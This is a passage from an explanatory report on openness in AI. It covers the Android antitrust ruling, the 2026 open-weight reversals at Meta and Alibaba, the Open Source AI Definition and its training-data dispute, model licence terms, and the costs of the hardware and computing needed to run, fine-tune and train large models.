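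To show that pre-installation mattered, the Commission compared Android with Windows Mobile, Microsoft's phone system. In 2016 more than 95% of searches on Android devices, which came with Google search installed, went through Google. On Windows Mobile devices, which came with Microsoft's Bing, under 25% did. People who bought Microsoft phones may have liked Microsoft's products more than most people, but that can hardly explain the whole gap.

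Google argued that forks would split Android into incompatible versions and that it needed the contracts to earn back its investment. The Commission answered that Google could have set technical standards for phones carrying its apps without banning the same manufacturers from selling other phones, and that the Play Store alone brought in billions of dollars a year. In October 2018 Google began letting European manufacturers sell forks alongside its own version, and began charging them for the Play Store and related apps. Until then, manufacturers had received those apps free, in effect in exchange for giving Google's search engine the best place on the phone.

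In 2022 the EU's General Court upheld most of the decision but annulled the part about revenue sharing and cut the fine to €4.125 billion. The EU's highest court rejected Google's final appeal on 2 July 2026 (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Google Android*, 2026). The judges accepted that users tend to keep the apps they find on a new phone, and that the ban on forks was liable to strengthen Google's dominance. They also held that the Commission did not have to work out what would have happened without the contracts, so the ruling does not settle whether Fire OS or any other fork would have won many customers.

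The Commission said it objected to the contracts for Google's closed apps, not to Android being open source. It considered those contracts illegal from 2011. By the final judgment, fifteen years later, phone makers, app developers and users had long since settled on Google's version of Android. Since 2025, Google has also developed Android entirely in private, publishing the code once a version is ready.

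### Whether openness entrenches large firms

Widder, Whittaker and West argue in *Open (For Business)* (2023; revised version in *Nature*, 2024) that open AI can strengthen the companies that already lead the industry. Building a model and offering it to many users both require large amounts of computing power. Publishing a model does not provide that power, so small companies usually rent it from large ones. When outsiders improve a tool such as PyTorch, they do free work for the firm whose products depend on it, and that firm has the most influence over the standards everyone else adopts.

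Companies can also use open models politically, by pointing to them as evidence that AI is a competitive market and asking governments for light regulation. The preprint by Widder and co-authors grew out of the observation that the loudest calls to exempt open source from the EU's AI Act came from large firms, which open models would in theory threaten.

Widder and colleagues give stronger evidence that openness does not by itself spread power than that it concentrates power. The cost of training and running large models supports the first claim. The second depends on what would have happened if the same firms had kept their models closed, which is hard to know. Android is probably the best example of openness concentrating power, since free code helped Google sign up manufacturers all over the world, but Google then relied on closed apps and restrictive contracts to keep them. Widder and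 colleagues also use "open" for products that are open only in their makers' marketing, including Llama 2, so some of their criticism does not apply to models released with code and data. They take no position on whether openness in AI is good overall.

Rivals also gain when a large firm gives away software or models, which answers the charge that openness helps only the firm that releases them. Amazon turned Google's Kubernetes into a product of its own. When Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open in October 2026, Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offered them for download, and smaller companies such as Groq and Together AI sold access to the model, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). The smaller companies could not have afforded to train it. However, Amazon, Google and Microsoft are among the giants that Widder and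 her co-authors have in mind.

Users can also expect lower prices, because a company cannot charge much more than the computing costs for access to a model that others also sell. It is hard to tell how much of the recent fall in prices comes from this, because closed models compete on price with one another as well as with open ones. Alibaba, for example, cut its price for text sent to its best model by 25% in November 2026, while keeping that model's weights closed.

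The most durable benefit is that a firm cannot take back the copies people already have. This protects users from a price rise or a cancelled service, but only for the model they downloaded. Competitors' models keep improving, so a copy from 2024 is of little use to a business that needs what the best models can do now.

### How motives differ

*Openness in AI and downstream governance* (Christopher Foster, 2025) compares firms' releases using research on value chains, the networks of companies that each do part of the work on a product. Manufacturers have usually handed their least profitable tasks to outside suppliers and kept the valuable ones. This pattern does not explain why AI companies give away model weights that they spent a fortune to make. One possibility Christopher Foster considers is that they are hurrying to build a market in which they expect a single winner. He calls their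 behaviour "strategic market openness".

His list of major open models up to August 2025 shows a rough pattern. Google and OpenAI, which sell access to their best models, had opened only lighter ones, and xAI had opened an old version of its Grok model. Meta and Alibaba, which have large incomes from advertising, shopping and cloud services, had opened leading models. Spolsky would predict this. But the French company Mistral released a leading model under the Apache 2.0 licence in 2023, though it had no large side business to support. A young company may gain customers, staff and investors from the attention, and a free model can be cheaper than advertising.

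Meta and Alibaba probably also wanted to hold back competing developers. The licences for early versions of Meta's Llama and for Alibaba's Qwen1.5 barred users from training other language models on their output, and a firm that only wanted models to be cheap would have no reason for such a rule. Zuckerberg has since defended such training, known as distillation, as part of "the principle that you can learn from anything you can observe" (Chan 2026, *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*). By then Meta was behind its main rivals, so it had more to gain from distillation than they did.

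Christopher Foster criticizes the leading firms' power but expects competition between them to benefit others. In earlier industries, large firms handed tasks to suppliers because the tasks earned little, but some later became profitable for the suppliers. Foster also expects openness to remain important in AI and perhaps expand. Events in 2026 only partly support his expectations, since Meta and Alibaba each changed course within months.

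### Reversals at Meta and Alibaba

Meta launched Muse Spark, the successor to Llama, on 8 April 2026 without releasing its weights. At first even paying customers could not get general access, so it was more closed than rivals' paid models (Fortune, 2026). On 10 August Meta opened Muse Glimmer, a small model that can run on a personal computer, and Zuckerberg published an essay warning against leaving control of advanced AI to a few companies or governments. Three weeks later Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 and would not say whether it would open the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*).

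Muse Spark Open followed on 15 October. Meta based it on version 1.2, so it was already behind the company's closed models. *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* (Riley, 2026) reports that developers pay nothing to adapt the model or put it in their own software. A company that sells it as a hosted service needs a separate agreement with Meta once its gross revenue passes $20 million in twelve months. This lets Meta ask for a share of the revenue from this complement, and it may also weaken the price competition that makes open models cheap. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Meta had introduced a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, which it wanted to keep proprietary. In effect, Meta had moved from opening its leading model to opening an older one, as xAI had done.

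Alibaba changed direction even faster. In August 2026 it published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, the first model in its top "Max" line that anyone could download. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company launched the successor on 16 November with closed weights, at $1.50 per million input tokens (a token is a short piece of text). At the launch Alibaba promised to open only small and medium-sized Qwen4 models, in stages, according to TMTPost's *阿里正式发布Qwen4*.

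Alibaba's new Qwen model was worth paying for. On Alibaba's own test of office work, the average cost of a task fell from $4.43 to $1.67, according to PyTorchKR's *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026). The model came first in only 4 of the 16 benchmarks that Alibaba published, so Alibaba's reason for closing it was not that it had beaten every other model.

The complements argument can explain both of Alibaba's decisions, which is a weakness. Alibaba rents out computing, so it gains if a free model makes more people want to rent. It also gains if people can get its best model only through its own service. Which gain is larger depends on Alibaba's market share and the quality of substitutes, both of which can change from one model to the next. Alibaba's business was much the same in November as in August, so knowing what it sold would not have been enough to predict the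 change.

Users have less protection against such a change in AI than in ordinary software. Redis's outside contributors could continue its development as Valkey. Companies that stay with Qwen3.8-Max can fine-tune it, but to match Qwen4-Max they would need to redo much of the training of a model with 2.4 trillion weights. Google and Meta gave up some of their control over Kubernetes and PyTorch by handing them to foundations, where other firms help write the next version, but Meta made no such arrangement for Llama. A business that relies on open models can reduce the risk by staying able to switch between several developers' models, but it still needs at least one of those developers to keep publishing good ones.

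## What an open AI model hands over and what it withholds

An AI model has several parts, and its developer decides separately whether to release each one. When Alibaba published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max in August 2026, it did not release the training data or methods. Its paid service of the same name accepted images and video as well as text, and up to a million tokens at once. The downloadable version accepted only text, and less of it at once, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, an article by DeepLearning.AI.

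### The parts of a model

| Part | What a recipient can do with it | What a recipient cannot do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture (the plan of the model's calculations) | Write a program that uses the weights correctly | Make sense of the file of weights |
| Weights | Run the model privately, keep it and fine-tune it | Use the model except through its owner's service |
| Inference code (the program that runs the model) | Get answers from the model straight away | Run the model without first writing such a program |
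| Training code, including settings | See how the developer prepared the data and trained the model | Repeat the training or check the developer's account of it |
| Training data | Look for the source of a bias or a copied passage, or retrain without it | Know what the model learned from |
| Evaluations (test questions, scoring programs and results) | Repeat the developer's tests | Check the published scores |
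| Licence | Use and share the other parts lawfully | Build a business on the model without legal risk |

An open-weight release normally includes the architecture and inference code, because the weights are of little use without them. Some developers add more. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model with a technical report and some of the software it uses to run AI agents at scale, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026). Other companies can use this software to run K3 efficiently, but not to train it again.

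Some parts of a model release are much less useful without the others. If a developer publishes a test and its model's score, anyone with the weights can confirm the score. But the model may have memorised the answers if the test questions were in its training data, and outsiders need that data to search for the questions.

### Why weights differ from source code

Suppose a hospital uses an open-weight model to draft replies to patients, and a nurse notices that it advises people to see a doctor less often when they write in broken English. The file of weights has no line that a programmer could find and correct. During training, the developer's computers gave it a batch of text, measured its error in predicting that text, and adjusted every weight slightly:

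new weight = old weight − η × g

Here g is the rate at which the error would grow if the weight increased, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. If a weight is 0.500, g is 2 and η is 0.001, the new weight is 0.498. The computers repeat this for billions of weights over a huge number of batches, and the published file contains only the final values. Many different sequences of batches could have produced 0.498, so nobody can work out from that number which texts were used in training.

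The hospital can still write 1,000 pairs of messages that describe the same symptoms in fluent and broken English, and count how often the advice differs. It can then fine-tune the model on corrected replies and run the test again. Researchers who have the weights can also study which internal calculations contribute to an answer. But the hospital would not learn whether the behaviour came from medical forums, from sample replies that the developer paid people to write, or from another model's output. Without knowing the source, it would have less idea of where else to look, and may correct the replies it tested but miss the same fault in replies to children.

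The Open Source Initiative argues in *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, a set of questions and answers, that training data is not a model's source code. Programmers can reliably rebuild Linux from its source, but even a model's own developer has trouble repeating a training run. Developers also don't necessarily go back to the data to change a finished model. This argument works well for small changes, since a company that wants replies in its house style needs only the weights. But a company that wants a model that has never learned from a certain newspaper would have to retrain it without those articles, which requires the data and the training code.

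### Closed, open-weight and fully documented models

A few developers publish nearly everything. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, releases its OLMo models with their training data, code and checkpoints (copies of the weights saved at intervals during training). Two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and Switzerland's national supercomputing centre released Apertus in September 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the Swiss group released "weights, data, training code".

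| | Closed model | Open-weight model | Fully documented model (OLMo, Apertus) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | The service receives every request | Users can run it themselves or choose a host they trust | Users can also check the training data for personal information |
| Price | The owner sets it | Hosts can compete, if the licence lets them | Any host can compete |
| Version changes | The owner can change or replace the model | A downloaded copy stays the same | A downloaded copy stays the same, and earlier checkpoints are available |
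| Withdrawal of service | The owner can cut off a customer | Existing copies keep working | Others can also train a successor, if they can afford to |
| Audit | Outsiders can test the answers | Outsiders can also study the internal calculations | Outsiders can also look for causes in the data |
| Adaptation | Customers can use the methods the owner offers | Users can fine-tune the model or alter it in other ways | Users can also retrain it on different data |
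| Reproduction | Outsiders cannot repeat the training | Outsiders cannot repeat the training | Outsiders can attempt it, but will rarely get identical weights |

A new version of a closed model can break products that depend on it. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou gave the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. Its accuracy at telling whether a number was prime fell from 84% to 51%. Critics of an early draft, which had tested only prime numbers, said the model had changed its usual guess rather than lost an ability. In either case, a business whose software relied on the old answers would have had a problem. OpenAI let developers keep using the March version temporarily, but it decided when to withdraw it.

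A closed model's owner can also stop serving a customer. In June 2025 Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude models with less than a week's notice, amid reports that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, which makes a coding tool. Moonshot could not cut off a company that runs K3 on its own machines.

Few organisations can run a model as large as K3 themselves, so most of its users send their data to a host. They can at least choose a host that keeps no customer data, as *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* points out. But the host may add its own terms. Databricks, a data company that offers Kimi models, forbids customers from using the models or their output to build competing AI systems.

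Full documentation is most clearly useful in research. In *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026), the Open Source Initiative describes a study in which researchers added new information to OLMo's training data and watched how the model memorised or forgot it. With only the finished weights, they could have seen what the model had learned by the end, but not how it learned it. A hospital that only wants help writing letters gains much less from the extra material and would probably choose whichever model writes better.

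### The Open Source AI Definition

The Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source software requires source code in the form a programmer would prefer for changing it, but it was unclear what that form was for an AI system. The initiative spent two years on the question and consulted more than 100 people from 27 countries, according to its *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025). Its board approved the Open Source AI Definition in October 2024.

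The Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI carries over the freedoms of open-source software, including use for any purpose. The developer must release the weights, the complete code used to train and run the system, and "data information" detailed enough for a skilled person to "build a substantially equivalent system". As part of this information, the developer must fully describe all the training data, including its origin and how it was selected, labelled and filtered. The developer must also state where to get any data that is publicly available or that a third party supplies, even for a fee.

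The definition requires only descriptions and lists, but according to the accompanying questions and answers, developers must also share any data they can legally pass on.

Volunteers tested the definition on existing models. OLMo passed, as did Google's older T5 and Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI. BLOOM, built by more than 1,000 researchers, would probably have passed with a different licence. Llama 2, Grok and Mistral's Mixtral failed because they lacked required parts, had incompatible terms, or both. The Open Source Initiative says these results are not certifications and that it will not review individual systems, so a developer that misuses the label mainly risks public criticism.

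### The dispute over training data

Critics immediately attacked the Open Source AI Definition. According to FOSS Force's *Avoid OSAID* (2025), their main complaint was that it did not require open training data, and some denied that "open source" could apply to AI at all. Bruce Perens, a co-founder of the Open Source Initiative, and Amanda Brock, who heads the industry body OpenUK, still opposed the definition a year later.

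The critics argue that someone who forks a model without its training data can modify it but cannot rebuild it, so the original developer keeps an advantage that open-source licences were meant to remove. Someone who forks PostgreSQL, by contrast, has everything its original developers have. A description of the training data is also hard to check, because readers would have no obvious way to notice if a developer left out pirated books.

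Defenders reply that many developers cannot lawfully publish their data. According to All Things Open, copyright exceptions in the European Union allow developers to train AI on protected works but not to redistribute them. Privacy law prevents a hospital from publishing patient records, and a text in the public domain in one country may be under copyright in another. Closed developers can train on all this material, so requiring open developers to publish their data would leave them with less to train on. The Open Source Initiative predicts that open-source AI would then occupy a "tiny" niche.

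The defenders' case is strongest for medical AI. If a hospital describes its records in detail, another hospital can assemble the same kind of dataset from its own patients and train a similar model. The second hospital still could not check whether the first model had memorised anyone's name. The case is weaker for models trained on public web pages, because pages disappear, as the initiative concedes. A list of web addresses that was enough to rebuild a model in 2024 may not be enough in 2030.

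One way around the dispute is to grade models by openness. The Model Openness Framework sorts them into three classes and put DeepSeek's R1, which was released without its training data, in the lowest, as Smith, Patel and colleagues (2026) note in *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI*. A contributor to the initiative's forum insisted, in the thread *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable*, that the definition give a yes-or-no answer, as the software definition does. Grades describe a model better, but a law or procurement rule that favours open-source AI still has to specify which models qualify.

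The leading developers have not accepted the compromise on data. In August 2026 Mozilla compared sixteen notable open releases and found that none supplied the data information that the definition requires. OLMo and Apertus show that developers can supply it, so Mozilla's finding applies to prominent models rather than to every model. Developers have reason to withhold a full list of sources, because it would help competitors and copyright owners who wanted to sue. Requiring the data itself would make little practical difference to developers who will not even describe it.

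According to the Joomla Community Magazine, the initiative had planned to update the definition by the end of 2026. In October it held a meeting on the definition's effects and practical use, but in November its website still listed version 1.0.

### What the licences restrict

A model can have a fully open licence and still come without its data. Half of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) have a licence approved by the Open Source Initiative. Many smaller models have no clear licence. In *Open Source AI Discovery*'s sample, 28% of models used Apache 2.0 or MIT, and 58% had an "unknown" licence.

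Meta's release of Llama 2 in 2023 made a different kind of licence well known. Most companies could use the model commercially for free, but a company whose products had more than 700 million users in the month before the release needed Meta's permission, which Meta could refuse. This restricted companies that were already that large, such as Google, but not a start-up that grew that large later. Meta also banned certain uses, so Llama does not meet the requirement that people may use a system for any purpose.

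Newer licences from Chinese developers target companies that sell access to the model. The terms in the table come mainly from Huxiu's August 2026 comparison, *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了*.

| Model | Who needs a separate agreement | How the licence measures size |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 to Llama 4 | Companies with over 700 million monthly users | Users of all the company's products just before release |
| Kimi K3 | Sellers of hosted models with over $20 million in revenue | Total revenue of the company and its affiliates over 12 months |
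| Qwen3.8-Max | Sellers of hosted models or AI work assistants with over $50 million in revenue | Total revenue of the company and its affiliates over 12 months |
| MiniMax M3 | Commercial products with over $20 million in annual revenue | Revenue of the product that uses the model |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Nobody (MIT licence) | No limit |

How a licence measures revenue matters as much as the threshold it sets. A start-up that earns $19 million a year entirely from hosting K3 owes Moonshot nothing, while a cloud company with $10 billion in revenue needs an agreement before it sells any access to K3. Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* calls the $20 million threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. But SiliconFlow, China's largest independent seller of such services, took in only about $7.7 million in 2025, according to Huxiu. The clause therefore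 mostly affects the big cloud companies, at least in China.

Moonshot's terms have become stricter. Its licence for Kimi K2, released in July 2025, only required very large businesses to display the model's name. Even that caused confusion, and Duan (2025), in *A new kind of badgeware license?*, asked whether the condition would apply to someone who used Kimi to clean a dataset and then trained a different model on it. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gives Moonshot credit for calling K3 "open weight" rather than open source.

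Alibaba released its smaller Qwen3.8-27B under Apache 2.0. The larger model's licence exempts internal use and many specialised products, so eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B* (2026) goes too far in describing this release as a way to attract developers who will have to pay once they succeed and need the larger model. But Alibaba can tighten its terms with each release. Later that August it published an experimental model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, whose licence requires every seller of hosted models or work assistants to get permission, whatever its revenue.

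These clauses may also keep prices up. Moonshot has asked Microsoft, Amazon and Google for as much as 30% of their revenue from K3, according to a Reuters report that Huxiu cites, though the talks were at an early stage. If c is a host's cost of producing a million tokens and r is the share of revenue it owes the developer, the lowest price at which it breaks even is

p = c / (1 − r)

Suppose it costs a host $10.50 to generate a million output tokens. A host that owes nothing can cover its costs at any price above that, but one that owes 30% of its revenue has to charge at least $15. On the day Moonshot released the weights, Willison found seven providers offering K3, most of them at Moonshot's price of $15 per million output tokens. One day's prices are weak evidence, and the hosts may have had no reason yet to undercut one another.

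On 13 August 2026 DeepSeek released new V4-Pro weights under the MIT licence, which lets any company offer the model for less than DeepSeek charges. The same day, DeepSeek announced that its own price for a million output tokens would rise from 6 yuan to 27 at peak times. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors that other companies could not match its costs. If he is right, customers who leave DeepSeek will not find a much cheaper host, although the higher price gives other hosts more room to compete.

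A licence can also exclude whole countries. MiniMax's video model H3 is not available under its standard terms in the United States, the European Union, Britain or South Korea. The company blamed lawsuits by Hollywood studios for the American exclusion and changing regulation for the others.

Courts have not settled whether copyright covers model weights, so it is unclear how far developers can enforce any of these terms. If it does not, a developer might be able to enforce the licence only against those who agreed to it, and not against someone who got the weights from a third party. A large cloud company is unlikely to build a service that ignores these terms before a court has ruled that copyright does not cover weights.

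### Influence over a finished model

Users of an open-weight model can sometimes influence its licence. MiniMax's licence for M2.7 banned all commercial use without written permission, and developers complained. Two months later the company allowed commercial use of M3 on the terms in the table, and some users thanked the company for listening. Users had no comparable influence over what went into the model.

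Outsiders have a harder time contributing to a trained model than to Linux, partly because their changes are harder to review. An engineer who wants to change Linux sends a patch, and a maintainer can read each line before accepting it. Someone who fine-tunes a model may change billions of numbers at once, and the developer cannot tell by reading them how else the model's behavior has changed. Outsiders can contribute more easily before training, by proposing data, filters and tests. If a company publishes only the finished weights, outsiders get the model after that stage is over.

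DeepSeek's models avoid discussing the Tiananmen Square massacre. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity fine-tuned DeepSeek's R1 model to answer such questions and published the result. Perplexity did not need DeepSeek's permission, but it had no say in DeepSeek's next model and would have to repeat the work on each new version.

Collaborative projects let more people take part earlier in a model's development. The researchers who built BLOOM formed working groups that chose its languages and data sources. BigCode, a project that trained models to write code, let programmers remove their own work from its dataset. Participants had real influence, but better models soon overtook BLOOM. OLMo and Apertus are better documented than almost any other model, but the institutions that build them make the decisions. Outsiders can examine and criticise those decisions in detail but cannot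 vote on them.

Smith and colleagues distinguish three kinds of power over openness in AI: deciding what counts as open, controlling what developers release, and choosing the values built into a model. They argue that a few large companies, standards bodies and platform owners have too much of all three. The group includes Slater and Widder, whose earlier work on big companies' use of open source has a different emphasis, and staff of Mozilla and the Open Source Initiative, which themselves help decide what counts as open.

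The paper's evidence comes from a two-day workshop for which 75 people registered. More than half were academics, about 15% came from industry, and most lived in the United States. The workshop is better evidence of what such people want than of who holds power. The organisers chose not to seek consensus, and some participants wanted laws to force companies to open their models, while others wanted limits where openness could cause harm. Participants also wanted communities to have real authority over AI systems, which can conflict with giving everyone the same freedoms.

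A Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand has run into this conflict. According to Mozilla, it builds speech models for te reo Māori under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. The Open Source AI Definition would let the broadcaster keep the recordings private, but would require it to let anyone use the finished model for any purpose. A company could then sell Māori speech recognition back to the people who made the recordings.

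## The chips, cloud services and training resources that open models need

A speech model for one language can run on an ordinary computer, but the largest open-weight language models cannot, even when their licences let anyone use them. How much equipment people need also depends on whether they want to run a model, fine-tune it or train a new one from scratch.

### Fitting Kimi K2 into memory

To answer at a useful speed, a computer has to hold the model's weights in fast memory. The space they need is

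memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Moonshot's Kimi K2 has 1 trillion parameters, also called weights. Storing them at 4 bits each takes 1 trillion × 4 ÷ 8 = 500 billion bytes, or 500 GB, since a byte is eight bits.

The 4-bit version, Kimi K2 Thinking, is 594 GB, according to Willison. Unsloth's *Kimi K2.6*, a guide to a later model in the series, says such files are larger than the formula predicts because Moonshot stores only the model's "experts" at 4 bits and everything else at 16. Experts are groups of weights that the model uses only some of the time, and they make up most of K2.

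K2 uses only 32 billion of its parameters for each token, which cuts the calculation to about a thirtieth of what using them all would require. The server must still store all of them, because the next token may need different experts. It also needs working memory for each user's conversation, and longer conversations need more.

| Machine | Memory | How much of the 594 GB file fits |
|---|---|---|
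| Ordinary laptop | 16 GB | 3% |
| One Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip | 80 GB | 13% |
| Server with eight H100s | 640 GB | All of it, with 46 GB left for conversations |
| Server with eight H200s, a later chip | 1,128 GB | All of it, with 534 GB left for conversations |

vLLM's *Kimi K2 Thinking*, a set of instructions from the makers of a popular program for running models, uses eight H200s as its standard configuration.

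An enthusiast can run K2.6 with less memory by using Unsloth's version, which is compressed to about 2 bits per parameter and needs roughly 350 GB. In 2025 Apple sold a desktop computer with 512 GB of memory for about $10,000. The compressed model predicts text noticeably worse, though, with a perplexity (a measure of error) of 2.41 instead of 1.84.

Moonshot's next large model made this harder. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1,400 GB of memory when stored at 4 bits each. Even two servers with eight H100s each could not hold them. Build Fast with AI's *Run Kimi K3 Locally* cites an estimate that it takes at least 1,680 GB to run the model in practice, the memory of 21 H100s.

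### What running, fine-tuning and training cost

On 24 November 2026, renting one Nvidia B300 chip cost $7.19 an hour, according to an index quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). A server with eight of them has enough memory for K3 and would cost about $42,000 a month at that price.

Suppose a hospital wants K3 to draft 20,000 letters a month, reading 2,000 tokens of notes and writing 500 tokens for each. Moonshot charges $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), so the hospital would pay $270 a month. A host can charge so little because one server handles many customers' requests at the same time. To keep patients' records private, the hospital could pay 150 times as much to run K3 on its own server, but it would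 more likely choose a smaller model. A model with 27 billion parameters needs only 13.5 GB of memory for its weights when each parameter is stored in 4 bits.

For training, the amount of calculation is roughly

operations = 6 × parameters used per token × number of training tokens

The table assumes that a B300 does a thousand trillion (10¹⁵) useful operations a second, which is less than half its top speed. Moonshot reported training K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens.

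| Task | Chip-hours | Cost at $7.19 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Run K3 on eight chips for a month | 5,840 | $42,000 |
| Fine-tune a 27-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens | 4.5 | $32 |
| Train K2 from the start | 830,000 | $6 million |
| Train a model with 100 times as much calculation as K2 | 83 million | $600 million |

Real projects cost more than this. A company that fine-tunes a model usually makes several attempts, and it may also pay people to write sample answers, who can easily cost more than the chips. The $6 million for K2 covers one successful training run, not failed experiments or salaries. Readers often mistake such figures for the cost of developing a model. DeepSeek spent about $294,000 on computing for the reinforcement learning that turned an existing model into R1, but that model had already cost several million dollars to train.

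Even with these additions, a small company can afford to fine-tune a model and a well-funded start-up can afford a training run like K2's, but very few organisations can spend $600 million on a single run.

### From the model down to the power supply

A hospital that runs an open model on a rented server needs more than the weights. A serving program such as vLLM loads the weights and queues the requests. It passes the calculations to CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures the chips, and somebody has to run a data centre with enough electricity and cooling for them. Some of these layers have open substitutes.

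| Layer | Open option | Who controls it | How well it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving software | vLLM | The PyTorch Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation | Companies run large services on it |
| Chip programming | Triton | Mainly OpenAI | Works on Nvidia and AMD chips, with each maker's own software underneath |
| Chip programming | ROCm | AMD | Trains and runs large models, on AMD's chips |
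| Chip design | RISC-V | RISC-V International, a Swiss non-profit | Common in small control processors, rare as the basis of AI chips |
| Chip manufacture | A design kit for SkyWater's 130-nanometre process | SkyWater and Google | Good enough for student and research chips, but decades behind AI chips |
| Data centre | Open Compute Project designs | A foundation started by Facebook and others | Large firms use the server and rack designs, but still have to pay for buildings and power |

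CUDA is free to download, but most of it is closed-source. Nvidia launched it in 2007, and programmers have since written a large amount of code for it, much of it tuned to particular Nvidia chips. CUDA's licence also forbids people from reverse-engineering the programs it produces in order to run them on other makers' chips.

A program written in PyTorch often runs on AMD's chips with few changes, because PyTorch can use ROCm instead of CUDA. In 2024 the Allen Institute for AI trained its 7-billion-parameter OLMo model twice, once on Nvidia chips and once on the AMD chips of LUMI, a public supercomputer in Finland, and the two versions performed almost equally well. But that December the analysis firm SemiAnalysis found so many bugs in AMD's software that it could not train models on AMD's newest chips without help from the company's engineers. OpenAI agreed in 2025 to buy enough AMD chips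 to draw six gigawatts of power. A customer of that size can expect such help, but a hospital can't, so it would probably rent Nvidia chips.

Triton lets programmers write one version of a calculation for both makers' chips, though they often still need to tune it for each. RISC-V is a free standard for the basic instructions that a processor carries out. Anyone may design a processor that uses it, but they have to pay for the design work and find a factory to make it. Nvidia, the leading firm, has put RISC-V control processors in its AI chips for years. This has saved it money but has not given buyers an alternative to its chips.

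The market for chips is more concentrated than the market for cloud services. Synergy Research Group put Amazon's share of worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure at 29% in the third quarter of 2025, Microsoft's at 20% and Google's at 13%. Those three shares alone contribute 0.14 to the market's Herfindahl-Hirschman Index. In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority found in July 2025 that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30–40% of the market.

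The world had AI chips equal to about 15.7 million H100s in late 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). Epoch AI estimated a few weeks later that Nvidia's chips provided more than 60% of that computing power, and Google's and Amazon's most of the rest. Nvidia's share alone brings the concentration index (the sum of squared shares) to at least 0.36. Customers mostly rent Google's and Amazon's chips through those companies' own clouds, so a developer who uses them to avoid Nvidia depends more on a cloud company. TSMC manufactures nearly all the leading AI chips, whoever designs them, so the index by manufacturer is close to 1.

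### Training across scattered computers

Several start-ups want to avoid large data centres by pooling chips over the Internet. This is difficult with ordinary training, in which each group of chips reads a different batch of text and works out how every weight should change. The groups then average their results before starting the next batch. This takes a moment inside a data centre, but Internet links are 100 to 1,000 times slower, according to *Decentralized Training Looms* by Pluralis, one of the start-ups.

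Epoch AI works through an example with DeepSeek V3, which has 671 billion parameters. Over a typical home connection that uploads 60 million bits a second, one exchange of results at 32 bits per parameter would take about eight days. Training needed about 235,000 exchanges, which would take about 5,000 years in total.

In 2023, Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a way round this called DiLoCo. Each group trains on its own for up to 500 batches, then sends only the total change to its parameters. In the DeepSeek example, that would cut 5,000 years to 10. Sending 4 bits per parameter instead of 32 would reduce that to about 15 months.

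The groups' copies of the model diverge between exchanges, which makes training less efficient. Going from one group to eight has about the same effect as losing a third of the computing power, and Epoch AI roughly projects that 10,000 groups would need six times as much computation as a single data centre. Each group also needs a complete copy of the model, so in practice most participants are small data centres, not people with laptops. Pluralis divides the model among the machines, so each needs room for only a few layers. It has trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model this way on volunteers' computers.

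Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, was trained over the Internet on 1 trillion tokens. The machines worked separately for about 38 minutes at a time, then spent 7 minutes exchanging results. The model scored about as well as a much smaller Qwen model trained with a similar amount of computation. Epoch AI estimated at the end of 2025 that even the largest training runs over the Internet had used about a thousandth of the computation used to train leading models such as xAI's Grok 4.

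Covenant AI finished a larger model in March 2026, with 72 billion parameters and about 1.1 trillion training tokens. By the formula above, its training run is still within the range of those Epoch AI had counted. The company compared its model with the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, released in 2023.

Decentralised training runs have grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, while frontier training runs have grown fivefold a year. If both rates continued, decentralised training would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that this will happen this decade, because organisers would have to gather far more chips than any volunteer project has managed. Folding@home, the largest such project so far, had enough computing power at its peak to train a model on the scale of GPT-4 in 100 days.

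Reinforcement learning may suit scattered computers better. Most of the work is generating attempts at problems, which machines can do separately with a slightly outdated copy of the model. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2 this way, with help from more than 800 machines, but it trained the larger INTELLECT-3 on a single cluster.

Pooling chips does not necessarily give their owners a say in the model, because in most of these projects one company writes the software and chooses the training data. The largest AI companies can also use the same methods to combine their own sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes how a company could spread a single training run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, though Epoch AI expects companies to build bigger data centres first.

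### Public supercomputers

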